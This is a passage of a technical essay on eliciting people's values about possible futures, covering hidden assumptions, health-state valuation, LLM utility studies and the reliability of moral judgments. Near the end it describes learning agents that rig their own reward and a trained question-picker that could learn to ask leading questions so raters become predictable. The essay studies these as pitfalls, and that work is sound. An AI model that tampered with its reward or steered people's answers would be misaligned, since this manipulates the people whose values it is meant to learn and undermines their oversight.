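Here w is a world that fits the description, B(w | x) is the probability the rater gives that world, and V(w) is how good the rater thinks it would be. The response model should use the difference between two of these scores.

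A value model needs V but not B. If a rater wrongly assumes that any world government would be elected, this mistake shouldn't raise the score of a future with an unelected one. But an answer q gives information about both, and the total splits into two parts:

I(V, B; q) = I(V; q) + I(B; q | V)

The left side is everything the answer teaches us about the rater's values and beliefs together. I(V; q) is what it teaches us about their values, and I(B; q | V) is what it would teach us about their beliefs if we already knew their values. To derive the identity, we write the left side as H(q) − H(q | V, B), then subtract and add H(q | V):

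H(q) − H(q | V, B) = [H(q) − H(q | V)] + [H(q | V) − H(q | V, B)]

A question can score highly on the total even if the answers reveal nothing about raters' values. Suppose a rater chooses between a world with one global government and a world of independent states. Half of all raters want elected rulers, and half want rule by unelected experts. The description leaves open whether the world government is elected, and raters are equally likely to assume either, whatever their values.

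| | Assumes it is elected | Assumes it is unelected |
|---|---|---|
| Wants elections | Picks the world government | Picks the independent states |
| Wants rule by experts | Picks the independent states | Picks the world government |

V is 1 if the rater wants rule by experts, and B is 1 if the rater assumes an elected government. Each is 0 otherwise. The rater picks the world government when exactly one of V and B is 1, so the answer is V exclusive-or B.

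Each answer has a probability of 0.50, so the entropy of the answer is 1 bit. If we knew both V and B, we could predict the answer with certainty, so I(V, B; q) is 1 bit. If we knew only V, each answer would still have a probability of 0.50, so I(V; q) is zero and I(B; q | V) is 1 bit. After the rater picks the world government, two kinds of rater remain possible, one who wants elections and one who wants rule by experts.

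A program that assumes an elected government would calculate that this question gives one bit of information about the rater's values. After the answer, it would assign probability 1 to a conclusion about those values that is wrong half the time.

The amount of information lost depends on how predictable the rater's assumption is. Say the rater assumes an elected government with probability p, regardless of their values. Their answer then gives 1 − H(p) bits of information about those values, where H(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p.

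| Probability that the rater assumes an elected government | Information about values |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 bit |
| 0.90 | 0.53 bits |
| 0.75 | 0.19 bits |
| 0.50 | 0 |

When we ask only one question, an unusual assumption has the same effect as a slip. A rater who always assumes an elected government but presses the wrong button one time in ten also gives us 0.53 bits. If the slips are independent, asking the same question again raises the total to 0.74 bits. But a rater with a fixed assumption gives the same answer again, so the total stays at 0.53 bits.

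Hidden assumptions also violate a condition of the guarantee for greedy questioning, that a rater's answers are independent given their values. Even if we knew a rater's values, their answer to one question about world government would help us predict their answer to the next, because the same assumption affects both. The guarantee applies again if the hypotheses cover beliefs as well as values, but then it applies to I(V, B; q), which includes information about beliefs when we want to learn only about values.

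### Separating values from assumptions

The simplest remedy is to write longer descriptions. In the example, adding the word "elected" raises the information about values from 0 to 1 bit. No description can specify everything, though, and each new detail can raise further questions, such as who may vote. Longer descriptions are also slower to read and harder to take in.

The decomposition helps us decide which details to add. If the assumption is independent of the rater's values, settling it is worth

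I(V; q | B) − I(V; q)

which is the information the answer would give with the point settled, minus the information it gives now. For the elections, this is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. For the design of the banknotes it is close to zero, because few raters' choices depend on it. A designer could list the likely gaps in a text, estimate this difference for each, and add a sentence only where the gain justifies the extra reading.

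We could also ask raters what they assumed. Someone who picked the world government and says they pictured an elected one has told us that they want elections. A program that plans only one question ahead would never ask this pair of questions, because neither answer alone gives any information about values, just as seeing only one of two coins doesn't reveal whether they match. The designer has to combine the questions into one query, which then yields 1 bit of information. That query requires two answers from the rater, so the longer description takes less effort when we know in advance which gap matters. Some raters also won't have assumed anything until we ask, and they may then make up an assumption that fits their choice.

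A third remedy is to include beliefs in the model. The sampling procedure for information gain then changes as follows:

1. Draw M hypotheses about the rater's values, and K sets of assumptions for each.
2. Calculate the probability of each answer for all M × K combinations.
3. For each hypothesis about values, average the probabilities over its K sets of assumptions. This gives P(q | V).
4. Use these averages to calculate the information gain as before.

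With M = 100 and K = 20, each answer to a candidate question takes 2,000 calculations instead of 100. If the program skips the averaging in step 3 and treats each combination as a separate hypothesis, it will estimate I(V, B; q) instead of I(V; q) and give the question about world government 1 bit instead of zero.

The probabilities of the assumptions could come from other raters' follow-up answers, or from a language model that lists the common ways to read a text. But a model of beliefs can't replace the other two remedies. When a question doesn't say how a world is governed, a rater who wants elections and assumes the world has them will answer exactly like one who wants rule by experts and assumes the world has that. We can't tell these two raters apart however many such questions we ask, so at least some questions must settle the assumption or ask about it.

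### Health states: a precedent with people

Health economists have asked people to judge short descriptions of this kind for decades. The EQ-5D-5L is a questionnaire that describes a person's health on five dimensions: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each has five levels, from no problems to extreme problems, which makes 5^5 = 3,125 possible health states. A value set, which is a value model in the sense used here, gives each state a score, where 1 means full health, 0 means as bad as being dead, and a negative score means worse than dead. Governments use these value sets. Multiplying a state's score by the years a patient spends in it gives quality-adjusted life-years, which health services use to decide whether a treatment is worth its price.

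Nobody could value all 3,125 states. Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2023), in *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L, a Generic Measure of Health-Related Quality of Life*, set out how they would build the British value set from 102 of them, or about 3 per cent:

1. Take the 86 states in the international protocol. They come in ten blocks of ten, each with eight states selected by statistical criteria, one mild state, and the worst state of all, which appears in every block.
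2. Add two new blocks with 16 more states. The team chose these from 64 candidates by checking which 16 gave the lowest prediction error when combined with the standard 86.
3. Interview 1,200 people, about 100 for each block. Each person values ten states.
4. Fit a model to the answers, and use it to score all 3,125 states.

The interviews use a method called time trade-off. *The EQ-5D-5L valuation study for Trinidad and Tobago* describes it as a series of choices between two hypothetical lives. Life A is some number of years in full health, and Life B is ten years in the state being valued. The interviewer changes the length of Life A until the person finds the two lives equally good. If Life A is then six years long, the state scores 6/10 = 0.6.

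For a state that seems worse than being dead, the interviewer adds ten years of full health to the start of Life B. If the person is then indifferent between the two lives when Life A lasts x years, the state scores (x − 10)/10. Someone who is indifferent at four years of full health gives the state −0.6, and someone who would accept no life at all gives it −1, the lowest possible score.

Unlike comparisons, time trade-off gives each state a value on a scale anchored at 0 and 1, as *Valuing health‐related quality of life* explains. A value model for futures could use a similar anchor. We might ask raters how many years of a flourishing civilisation, followed by human extinction, would be as good as a thousand years in the described world. The answer would indicate whether the rater finds the world better than extinction, but it would also depend on their views about how long humanity should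 last.

The 102 states are enough because the basic model is additive. It needs only 20 weights, one for each of the four levels below "no problems" in each of the five dimensions. *Valuing health‐related quality of life* (Devlin, Shah and colleagues, 2017) used 20 parameters to extend the answers of 996 people in England to all 3,125 states. Adding a separate weight for each combination of levels in two dimensions would require 160 more, because there are 10 pairs of dimensions and 4 × 4 combinations in each. The 102 states could not determine all 180 weights, however many people valued each state.

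Critics of the English study complained that its design couldn't detect such interactions. Rowen and colleagues replied that an additive model has been good enough for this purpose, and that a design that covered every possible interaction would require an unmanageable number of states. They planned to test models with a term for having severe or extreme problems on more than one dimension. Someone designing a set of futures to rate could similarly add one weight for worlds in which several things go badly wrong.

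In their protocol, adding states improved the model's predictions, while collecting more answers per state did not. If this holds for futures, a designer with 10,000 ratings should spread them over many worlds. Choosing the states most common among patients did not improve predictions for those states, and it biased the value set. We would expect this if a weighted sum fits well, even though it seems to conflict with the case for asking about the target set. Under a weighted sum, all the states share the same weights, so the best questions are those that determine the weights most precisely, even if nobody is ever in the states they describe. This argument no longer holds if the weights change from one kind of world to another.

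Value sets often use comparisons as well, in what economists call a discrete choice or stated-choice experiment. *Estimating the EQ-5D-5L value set for the Philippines* used 28 blocks of seven pairs, or 196 of the almost 4.9 million pairs that 3,125 states can form. An older version of the questionnaire has three levels per dimension and so only 243 states. *Valuation of the EQ-5D-3L in Russia* used 60 pairs and also had people value 28 states directly. Eighteen of those 28 states came from an orthogonal design, which balances the levels of the dimensions against each other. Severe pain then appears equally often with each level of mobility, so researchers can separate people's dislike of pain from their dislike of immobility.

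The Russian team took its pairs from a Bayesian efficient design. To make one, the designer gives the weights a rough prior and looks for the set of pairs that should give the most precise estimates on average. Under the most common measure of precision, and with enough answers, this is close to maximising information gain about the weights. The designer chooses all the pairs before the first interview, so they can't be adapted to each person's answers. That matters less here than it would when modelling one person's values, because the aim is a single set of weights for a whole country.

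Even these short descriptions leave gaps for raters to fill. *Dealing with the health state 'dead' when using discrete choice experiments* asked people to compare 50 pairs of health states without mentioning how long each state would last or what would happen afterwards. A rater might prefer severe pain to moderate depression if they imagine the pain lasting a week, but not if they imagine it lasting a lifetime. Time trade-off fixes the duration at ten years but leaves other details unspecified, such as the person's age, income and family.

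The British value set is now complete. In *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2026) report that they carried out the planned 1,200 interviews and chose a model that allows for some people generally giving higher scores than others. The worst state scores −0.57, according to *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* by OHE, a health economics research organisation. The ABPI, the pharmaceutical industry's trade association, reports in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* that NICE, which assesses treatments for the National Health Service, confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the new values.

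The old values dated from the early 1990s. NICE argues that they probably no longer reflect what people think about health, citing research in other countries that found substantial changes over time. A value model for futures would also become outdated, and the futures it is used to evaluate may be more than thirty years away.

Ratings of about a hundred well-chosen descriptions can be used to estimate scores for thousands of others, provided that a small set of weights is enough. But health states are an easy case, because they have five familiar dimensions and most people have experienced some pain or worry. Researchers can also ask patients what their own health state is like.

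### Language models that compare outcomes

In the closest existing experiment to choosing pairs of described worlds, *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short outcomes and asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of them. The outcomes included "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation". The prompt presented both options as observations about the state of the world and included the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?"

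The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs. For most experiments, the researchers asked a model each question ten times and varied which outcome came first. When models had no clear preference, they often picked the same letter in both orders. Averaging over the orders turned such answers into a 50–50 split and improved predictions of held-back choices.

They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve. Outcome x has a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

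P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Unlike the logistic model, this lets some outcomes produce less consistent answers than others. Suppose x has a mean 1 point higher than y. If both have a standard deviation of 0.5, the respondent picks x with probability 0.92. If the standard deviation of y is 2, this falls to 0.69. A vague description might well have a large variance, because a respondent who fills the gaps differently each time will give different answers. The model treats this variation as noise, though, so it can't reveal which assumption caused it.

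The fit gives each outcome its own mean and variance and uses no attributes, so it needs 1,000 numbers for 500 outcomes and can't score an outcome that has never been in a comparison. To see whether language models represent these utilities internally, Mazeika and colleagues trained a simple linear formula to predict each outcome's mean and variance from the numbers inside the model as it reads the outcome's description. In larger models, this was almost as accurate as the separate fit. The formula could also score a new description, which a value model for futures would have to do.

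The program chose which pairs to compare in this way:

1. Compare each outcome with a fixed number of others, chosen at random, and fit the Thurstonian model.
2. Among the pairs not yet compared, find those whose estimated means are closest.
3. Keep the ones whose outcomes have so far been in the fewest comparisons.
4. Ask about a random batch of these pairs, and add other pairs at random if there are too few.
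5. Fit the model again and repeat.

Mazeika and colleagues report that this gave more accurate results than random pairs for the same number of questions. But the rule differs from information gain, because two estimates can be close for different reasons. The following examples use the logistic model.

| Pair | True difference in score | Estimated difference | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
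| Well-established tie | Certainly 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain tie | +3 or −3, equally likely | 0 | 0.72 bits |
| Uncertain lead | +5 or −1, equally likely | +2 | 0.50 bits |

A program that selected only for close estimates would score both ties equally, and above the uncertain lead. But we would learn nothing from asking about the well-established tie, because we already know the respondent would answer at random. The program's count of earlier comparisons helps, because we usually know more about outcomes that have been in many comparisons. The count is a crude substitute for uncertainty, though, because it ignores the answers. It also ignores that we learn less from ten comparisons with a much worse outcome than from ten with a similar one. Calculating the information gain would require a posterior distribution over the means, whereas this program uses only a single best estimate of each.

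Favoring options with close estimates also means asking human raters many questions in which the options seem about equally good, so their answers are likely to depend on small matters such as the order of the texts.

Mazeika and colleagues report that a single set of utilities explained models' answers increasingly well as the models became more capable. The largest models gave circular answers (preferring x to y, y to z, and z to x) in fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples, compared with the 25 per cent expected from tossing a coin for each pair.

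*How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) later used the same method, asking GPT-5.1 to compare every pair of 144 short scenarios about how an AI system might teach. The fitted utilities agreed with 92.79 per cent of the model's preferences, and 99.78 per cent of the sampled triples contained no circular preferences. The study didn't need a method for choosing pairs, because a program could present all 10,296 to the model ten times each. A person who compared each pair once, at one pair a minute, would need more than 21 eight-hour days.

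However, consistent answers don't show that the fitted scores measure values. A respondent who always fills the gaps in a description the same way gives it a single score S(x), so their answers will never be circular, even if their assumptions are absurd.

*Utility Engineering* reports some evidence that assumptions affect the scores. "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" fits several possible worlds, which differ in which candidate wins. In more capable models, the utility of this outcome was close to the average utility of the individual candidates' victories, weighted by how likely each was. This matches the formula for S(x), with B as the model's beliefs about who would win.

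This makes the paper's most widely quoted results harder to interpret. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would exchange about ten American lives for one Japanese life, based on its choices between outcomes in which various numbers of people survive. But they asked the model about the state of the world that each observation implies. News that a thousand people have survived a disease implies that at least a thousand people had it, and how surprising or worrying this is depends on the country. To separate how the model values the lives from what the news implies about the world, each option would have to specify what happens to both groups.

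Mazeika and colleagues also trained a small model to reproduce the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. For each question, a language model played six citizens, with profiles based on American census data, and voted between two outcomes. After training on 10,196 questions, the small model matched the majority vote on 90.6 per cent of 2,550 others, up from 73.2 per cent before training. This is close to a value model for described outcomes, but no people rated the outcomes. The questions covered only 373 outcomes, each of which appeared in about 55 training questions on average, so the test shows that the model can predict choices between new pairs of familiar outcomes, but not how well it would predict choices involving new outcomes.

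### From answers to behaviour

With language models, researchers can at least test whether choices between descriptions predict anything else. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models in four domains: political policies, and lives saved grouped by religion, by nationality and by animal species. On average, the utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back from the fitting.

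They then told the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations for a competition. They said in the prompt that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the text won. That outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models, which did not see the outcomes, judged which of the two texts was better. The researchers ran the same test with other differences between the prompts.

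| First version | Second version | Judges preferred the first |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome that the model ranks high | Outcome that it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do well | Doesn't urge it | 76.8% |
| Calls the model world-class | Calls it skilled | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The result for high-ranked outcomes was indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The other rows show that the models could write better or worse and the judges noticed. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices between outcomes are not evidence that the preferences motivate a model elsewhere.

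Other possible explanations are that a model doesn't treat the sponsor as real, or that its training leads it to work equally hard for any legitimate cause. In the second case, its choices could still reflect how it would judge outcomes, which is what matters for a value model. The experiment tests whether a model tries harder for an outcome it prefers. A model could have preferences without doing so, just as a judge can have views about a case without writing a better judgment when they like the result.

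Other experiments do find a connection between preferences and behaviour. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 language models carry out the tasks they chose. The models still had stable preferences, which were stronger and more coherent in more capable models. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models had to complete a task that would lead to a donation, and how long they persisted depended on who would receive it. These experiments tested preferences about tasks and causes, so they don't show that a model would act on its ranking of whole worlds.

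*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) made a more direct comparison by fitting preferences to models' answers and using those preferences to predict the results of games. In these games, players' choices affected their own payoff, another player's payoff and the environment. Outcomes for the environment were often worse than predicted, although this varied between models and games.

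The same paper points out that a model that pursues only its own payoff can still produce good results for the environment, so its behaviour alone doesn't reveal whether it puts any weight on the environment. Observing what people do instead of asking them about descriptions would have a similar problem. A person's vote for a world government reflects both what they want and what they think that government would do.

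## How reliable are people's answers about unfamiliar futures?

The response model assumes that a rater has values before the first question and that these don't change during questioning. It also assumes that, given those values, no answer affects any other, and the chance of an error depends only on how close the two scores are. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, warn that moral judgments can change over time and depend on the order of the questions, so they may not fit assumptions like these.

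Nobody seems to have tested the assumptions on pairs of whole worlds. The closest evidence comes from choices between patients, surveys about happy populations and human extinction, and a simple delivery game.

### The same choice on ten days

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, the patients differed in the years of life they would gain, their elderly dependents, their time on the waiting list, their weight and the hours they could work afterwards. Participants made 60 choices in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Most pairs were random, but six came up twice in every session, with the sides and the order of the features shuffled to make them harder to recognise.

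In three of the six cases, almost everyone favoured the same patient, and participants made their usual choice at least 99 per cent of the time. In the other three, which divided people, they did so 86 to 88 per cent of the time. Someone who chose by tossing a coin 20 times would score about 59 per cent, because one patient usually comes out slightly ahead by chance. Only 5 of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time in all six cases.

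Accidental selections explain little of this inconsistency, because the program asked people to confirm each choice and they went back less than 2 per cent of the time. Haste doesn't seem to explain it either, since people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. In one case, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the others.

People's answers are unstable partly because some choices are close. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each participant's answers and calculated the difference between the two patients' scores for that person. In the divisive cases, answers were more stable when the difference was larger, as the response model predicts. But the correlation was only 0.43, and some participants were far less consistent than others.

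The researchers tested whether people's weights stayed the same by training a separate model on each session and comparing the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. They made the same comparison between different people, and for a simulated participant who followed one rule without error.

| Models compared | Agreement, first study | Agreement, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Different sessions of the same person | 81% | 80% |
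| Different people | 75% | 73% |
| Different sessions of the simulated participant | 88% | 89% |

Boerstler and colleagues take the gap between the first and last rows as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. They may be right, but the simulated participant never made a mistake. A real person with fixed weights who errs on close calls would also produce somewhat different models each day, so the comparison can't distinguish shifting weights from such errors. The small gap between the first two rows is more surprising. By this measure, people agreed with themselves only 6 or 7 percentage points more than with strangers.

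Pooling the answers of many raters can hide disagreement between them. In one of the repeated cases, participants chose the first patient 53 per cent of the time overall, but individuals made their own usual choice 86 per cent of the time. So most participants had a view, and the overall split was nearly even because their views were opposed.

The samples were small and mostly from the United States, and 30 of the 82 people who started the second study gave too few answers to be included. If careless participants were more likely to drop out, the true figures are worse. A choice between two patients with five features each is also much easier to grasp than a choice between two worlds.

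### What a wrong noise level does

Suppose that two equally likely hypotheses about a rater predict opposite answers to a question. If the program assumes that the rater gives the answer predicted by the true hypothesis 95 per cent of the time, it calculates an expected gain of 0.71 bits. If the true figure is 70 per cent, the expected gain is only 1 − H(0.70) = 0.12 bits.

The lost information matters less than what the program does with the answer. It raises one hypothesis to a probability of 0.95, when 0.70 would be correct. If it has backed the true hypothesis, the base-2 logarithm of that hypothesis's probability rises by 0.93. If it has backed the false one, the probability of the true hypothesis falls from 0.50 to 0.05, and the logarithm falls by 3.32. With a true reliability of 70 per cent, the average change is

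0.70 × 0.93 − 0.30 × 3.32 = −0.35 bits.

So the program believes that it has gained 0.71 bits, but by this measure its beliefs are now worse than before it asked.

| True reliability | Information in the answer | Average change if the program assumes 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.71 bits | +0.71 bits |
| 86% | 0.42 bits | +0.33 bits |
| 70% | 0.12 bits | −0.35 bits |

If the rater's true reliability is below about 78 per cent, the program would do better to ignore the rater than to trust them as much as it does. Trusting them too much also makes the program stop too soon. If it is set to stop when a hypothesis reaches 95 per cent probability, it stops after one answer and is wrong three times in ten. With the correct noise level, it would continue until one hypothesis was ahead by four answers.

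A designer can estimate the noise by repeating questions, preferably on different days. If a rater gives the expected answer with probability r each time, two answers to the same question agree with probability r² + (1 − r)². This is 0.905 when r is 0.95 and 0.58 when r is 0.7, so a few dozen repeated questions are enough to tell the two apart. Boerstler and colleagues recommend repeating questions whenever the stakes are high and some of the choices will be difficult. But repetition can't detect a mistake the rater makes every time, such as the fixed assumption about an elected government in the last section.

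### Happy and unhappy populations

Participants in *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) judged short descriptions of whole populations, which are closer to descriptions of futures than descriptions of kidney patients are. One study divided 474 Americans into two groups. The first group imagined a world of 1,000 people, some of whom always feel as if they were falling in love, while the rest always feel as if they were being tortured. Participants said what percentage would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world at all. The average answer was about 76 per cent, or about three happy people for each unhappy one. The second group imagined a world in which everyone has both feelings at different times, and said on average that people would have to be happy 75 per cent of the time.

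This could mean that people give suffering more weight than happiness, or just that they think torture is more intense than love. A second study therefore gave 356 people a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the greatest bliss), with −1 and +1 only slightly different from a neutral state. Each participant saw one of four versions.

| Happy people | Unhappy people | Average answer | Answer if we simply add up the scale | Implied weight on a unit of suffering |
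|---|---|---|---|---|
| +100 | −100 | 72% | 50% | 2.6 |
| +1 | −1 | 65% | 50% | 1.8 |
| +100 | −1 | 62% | 1% | about 160 |
| +1 | −100 | 82% | 99% | 0.05 |

To calculate the last column, we assume that a world's value is its total happiness minus k times its total suffering, then find the k that makes this value zero at the average answer. Someone who judged populations this way would have the same k in every row, but k varies by a factor of more than 3,000. Participants did respond to intensity, as Caviola and colleagues emphasise, but their average answer moved only from 62 to 82 per cent, while the scale implies a move from 1 to 99.

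No one contradicted themselves here, because each person saw only one version. People may also not have taken the scale literally, since it's hard to imagine a feeling exactly a hundred times as good as another. But a program would use the scale's numbers as given. If it learned the weight of suffering from questions like those in the third row, it would badly mispredict answers to those like the fourth.

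This fits older findings on insensitivity to scale, which Caviola and colleagues review. In one study, people would pay roughly the same amount to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds, at least when they saw only one of the numbers. Showing people two numbers side by side might help, but they can still focus on the wrong ones. In another study, participants preferred saving 225 out of 300 people to saving 230 out of 900.

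Caviola and colleagues also found that participants judged it better to add suffering people to an already miserable world, provided that the newcomers suffered less than the rest and so raised average happiness. Prompting people to reflect strengthened the preference for the population with the better total happiness.

Whether people are asked to judge a world or to create it may affect their answers as much as the numbers do. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, people who were asked when they would press a button to create a new world wanted about 100 happy people for each unhappy one. The figure deserves some caution because it comes from an advocacy group's summary of work by Caviola and colleagues. But a difference between 3 to 1 for judging a world and 100 to 1 for creating one would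 make sense, because people can think a world is better than nothing and still refuse to be responsible for its victims. Anyone building a value model needs to know which of the two judgments it is learning.

### Extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said which difference was greater, the one between the first and second outcomes or the one between the second and third. People who choose the second difference find extinction uniquely bad, since only extinction rules out any recovery.

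The researchers tried five versions on 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States.

| Version | Found extinction uniquely bad, Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Plain description | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a very long and very good future | 77% | 67% |

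Most of these shifts don't show that people are unreliable. The zebras, the sterility and the wonderful future all change what happens, so a person with fixed values can answer each version differently without being inconsistent. The reminder was that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and have a long future, but that there is no future after extinction. Much of this follows from the plain description, so it is more troubling that the reminder doubled the share in both countries.

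Schubert and colleagues conclude that people often neglect the long term unless someone mentions it, and that answers given without a reminder may not reflect their considered views. Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were indeed more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. But the reminder directs attention to one consideration among several, and a reminder about the people dying might have shifted answers the other way. The usual response model cannot represent either effect, because it gives each outcome one score and treats departures from that score as random.

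Ordinary comparisons would have missed the disagreement, because 83 per cent of participants in the plain British version ranked the outcomes in the same order and so would have given the same answers to all three pairs. To measure the differences, a program could ask raters to choose between 80 per cent of people certainly dying and a coin toss between no catastrophe and extinction. If raters judge gambles by their average value, those who find extinction uniquely bad will take the certain loss, and those who think the first difference, between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying, is greater will take the coin toss. It seems likely that many of the latter would refuse to risk extinction on a coin toss, which would show that gambles and direct questions about the differences don't measure the same thing.

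More recent surveys found a similar gap. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), 63 per cent of one American sample agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. Another American sample ranked it sixth of eight issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. People who agree with the statement in isolation may not be comparing extinction risk with other priorities such as healthcare.

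### Are the values there before the question?

All this could be true even if people have fixed values and report them badly. Psychologists have another explanation, called preference construction: people often have no ready-made preference and form one when asked. They use whatever comes to mind, including the wording, the other option and their previous answers. The case for this is strongest when the subject is unfamiliar. Most people have chosen between tea and coffee many times and know which they prefer, but few have considered whether they would accept a world government in exchange for a longer life.

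The order of questions matters if an earlier question supplies some of the material for a later answer. Coleman and colleagues tested this on 1,000 Americans. Everyone said how likely extinction would have to be this century to become the highest priority, but half of them first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of one million. The median answer about extinction was 20 per cent without the city question and 9.5 per cent with it. The groups were assigned at random, so a difference in their prior values is unlikely to explain this. The earlier question changed the later answer, which violates the assumption of independence.

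However, when both groups then chose between spending on extinction risks and on five current issues, their priorities were nearly identical. Some judgments may therefore be much more fixed than others, and a designer can find out which by randomising the order of questions.

An adaptive questionnaire can amplify a small influence on a rater's answers. Suppose a rater has no view on whether health matters more than self-government and picks health at random. They now think of themselves as someone who cares about health, and on a similar question they pick it again with probability 0.90. If they do, a program that starts with two equally likely hypotheses and treats each answer as 95 per cent reliable will assign a probability of 99.7 per cent to the rater putting health first. It will then move on to finer questions about health. Further answers will probably confirm the result, because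 by then it may be true, but the rater could just as easily have ended up putting self-government first.

We can't tell from the kidney study whether this happens. People's answers were fairly consistent for two weeks, but they could have been based on a value people already had or on a rule they made up on the first day and remembered.

### Learning processes that can be steered

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse an agent that learns its goal while pursuing it. Their example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent which to become and adopts the goal that parent recommends. Becoming a banker is easier, and adopting that goal is worth 10 points, while adopting the goal of becoming a doctor is worth 1.

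What the question does depends on what the parents would say:

- If the parents are sure to agree, asking either one reveals a fact that the child can't alter. The process is then uninfluenceable.
- If each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other, the child can't make "banker" more likely by choosing whom to ask. The process is unriggable, which means that the expected result is the same whatever the learner does. But when the parents disagree, the choice of parent still determines the goal.
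- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child can pick the goal by picking the parent, and a child who wants points will ask the mother.

Formally, a process is uninfluenceable if

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

where R is a reward function, h is the history of actions and observations, and the sum is over the possible environments μ. Each environment settles the probabilities of the reward functions by itself, and the history matters only as evidence about which environment is the real one. This is what the response model assumes about a rater. If people construct their values while answering, no fact about them before the first question settles R, and the equation fails.

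Unriggability alone gives too little protection. In another example from the paper, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that colour wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each colour is still rewarded half the time, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is easier than winning, so the agent will swap the rewards.

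Questions that change a rater's values create a problem for a program that chooses questions by information gain. Suppose a rater is equally likely to hold either of two views, and a leading question would persuade anyone of the first. Asking it reduces the entropy about the rater's view from 1 bit to 0. But everyone gives the same answer, so the entropy of the answer, H(q), is 0, and the answer carries no information about what the rater thought before. The two formulas for information gain, which are equal when values stay fixed, now give 1 bit and 0 bits.

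The programs described so far treat a rater's values as fixed, so they wouldn't select a question because it is leading. But a program trained by trial and error, and rewarded when its model of the rater's values predicts later answers, could learn to select leading questions, because a rater's answers are easy to predict once the rater has been persuaded.

Stuart Armstrong has proposed limiting this with what he calls one-step hypotheticals. The learner relies only on short questions about an imagined situation, which the person answers at once, with no chain of questions or arguments leading up to them. This is meant to reach values that people have never put into words while leaving little room to create new ones.

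Taken strictly, this would mean asking each rater only one question. The program could still use one person's answer to choose the next person's question. But it would then learn about a population, which can look undecided even when its members aren't, as in the evenly split kidney case. A looser version would give each rater a few short questions with long breaks between them.

Even a single step can change people's answers. Participants in the extinction study answered only a ranking question and one follow-up, yet a short reminder doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. One-step hypotheticals limit how far a sequence can lead someone, but the designer still has to choose the wording of each step.

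### Training raters to fit the model

We can change how people answer instead of changing the response model to suit them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a game in which a delivery vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gets 50 for reaching its goal. Participants learned these rules, then compared pairs of short paths.

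Two response models make different predictions about such comparisons. The partial-return model predicts that people prefer the path that collects more points, while the regret model predicts that they prefer the one closer to the best possible decisions. For example, a path that picks up a coin while heading away from the goal can be the preferred one under the partial-return model but not under the regret model.

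The researchers tried to push people towards one model or the other in three ways:

- They displayed each path's partial return or regret next to it, without telling people to use the number. With about 40 participants in each group, the answers fitted the intended model significantly better than a control group's did.
- They taught people to calculate one of the two quantities. This also worked for both models, with ten participants per group. When people then moved to a different game, the training carried over for partial return but not for regret, perhaps because regret is tiring to calculate.
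- They changed only the question. "Which path do you prefer?" became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" With nine participants per group, the shifts were small, and only the one towards partial return was significant.

The program usually learned better rewards when people's answers fit the model more closely. People trained in partial return gave answers that closely matched that model, but the program learned relatively poor rewards from them. In a version of the game with random teleports, a question meant to favour a third model instead shifted people significantly towards the regret model.

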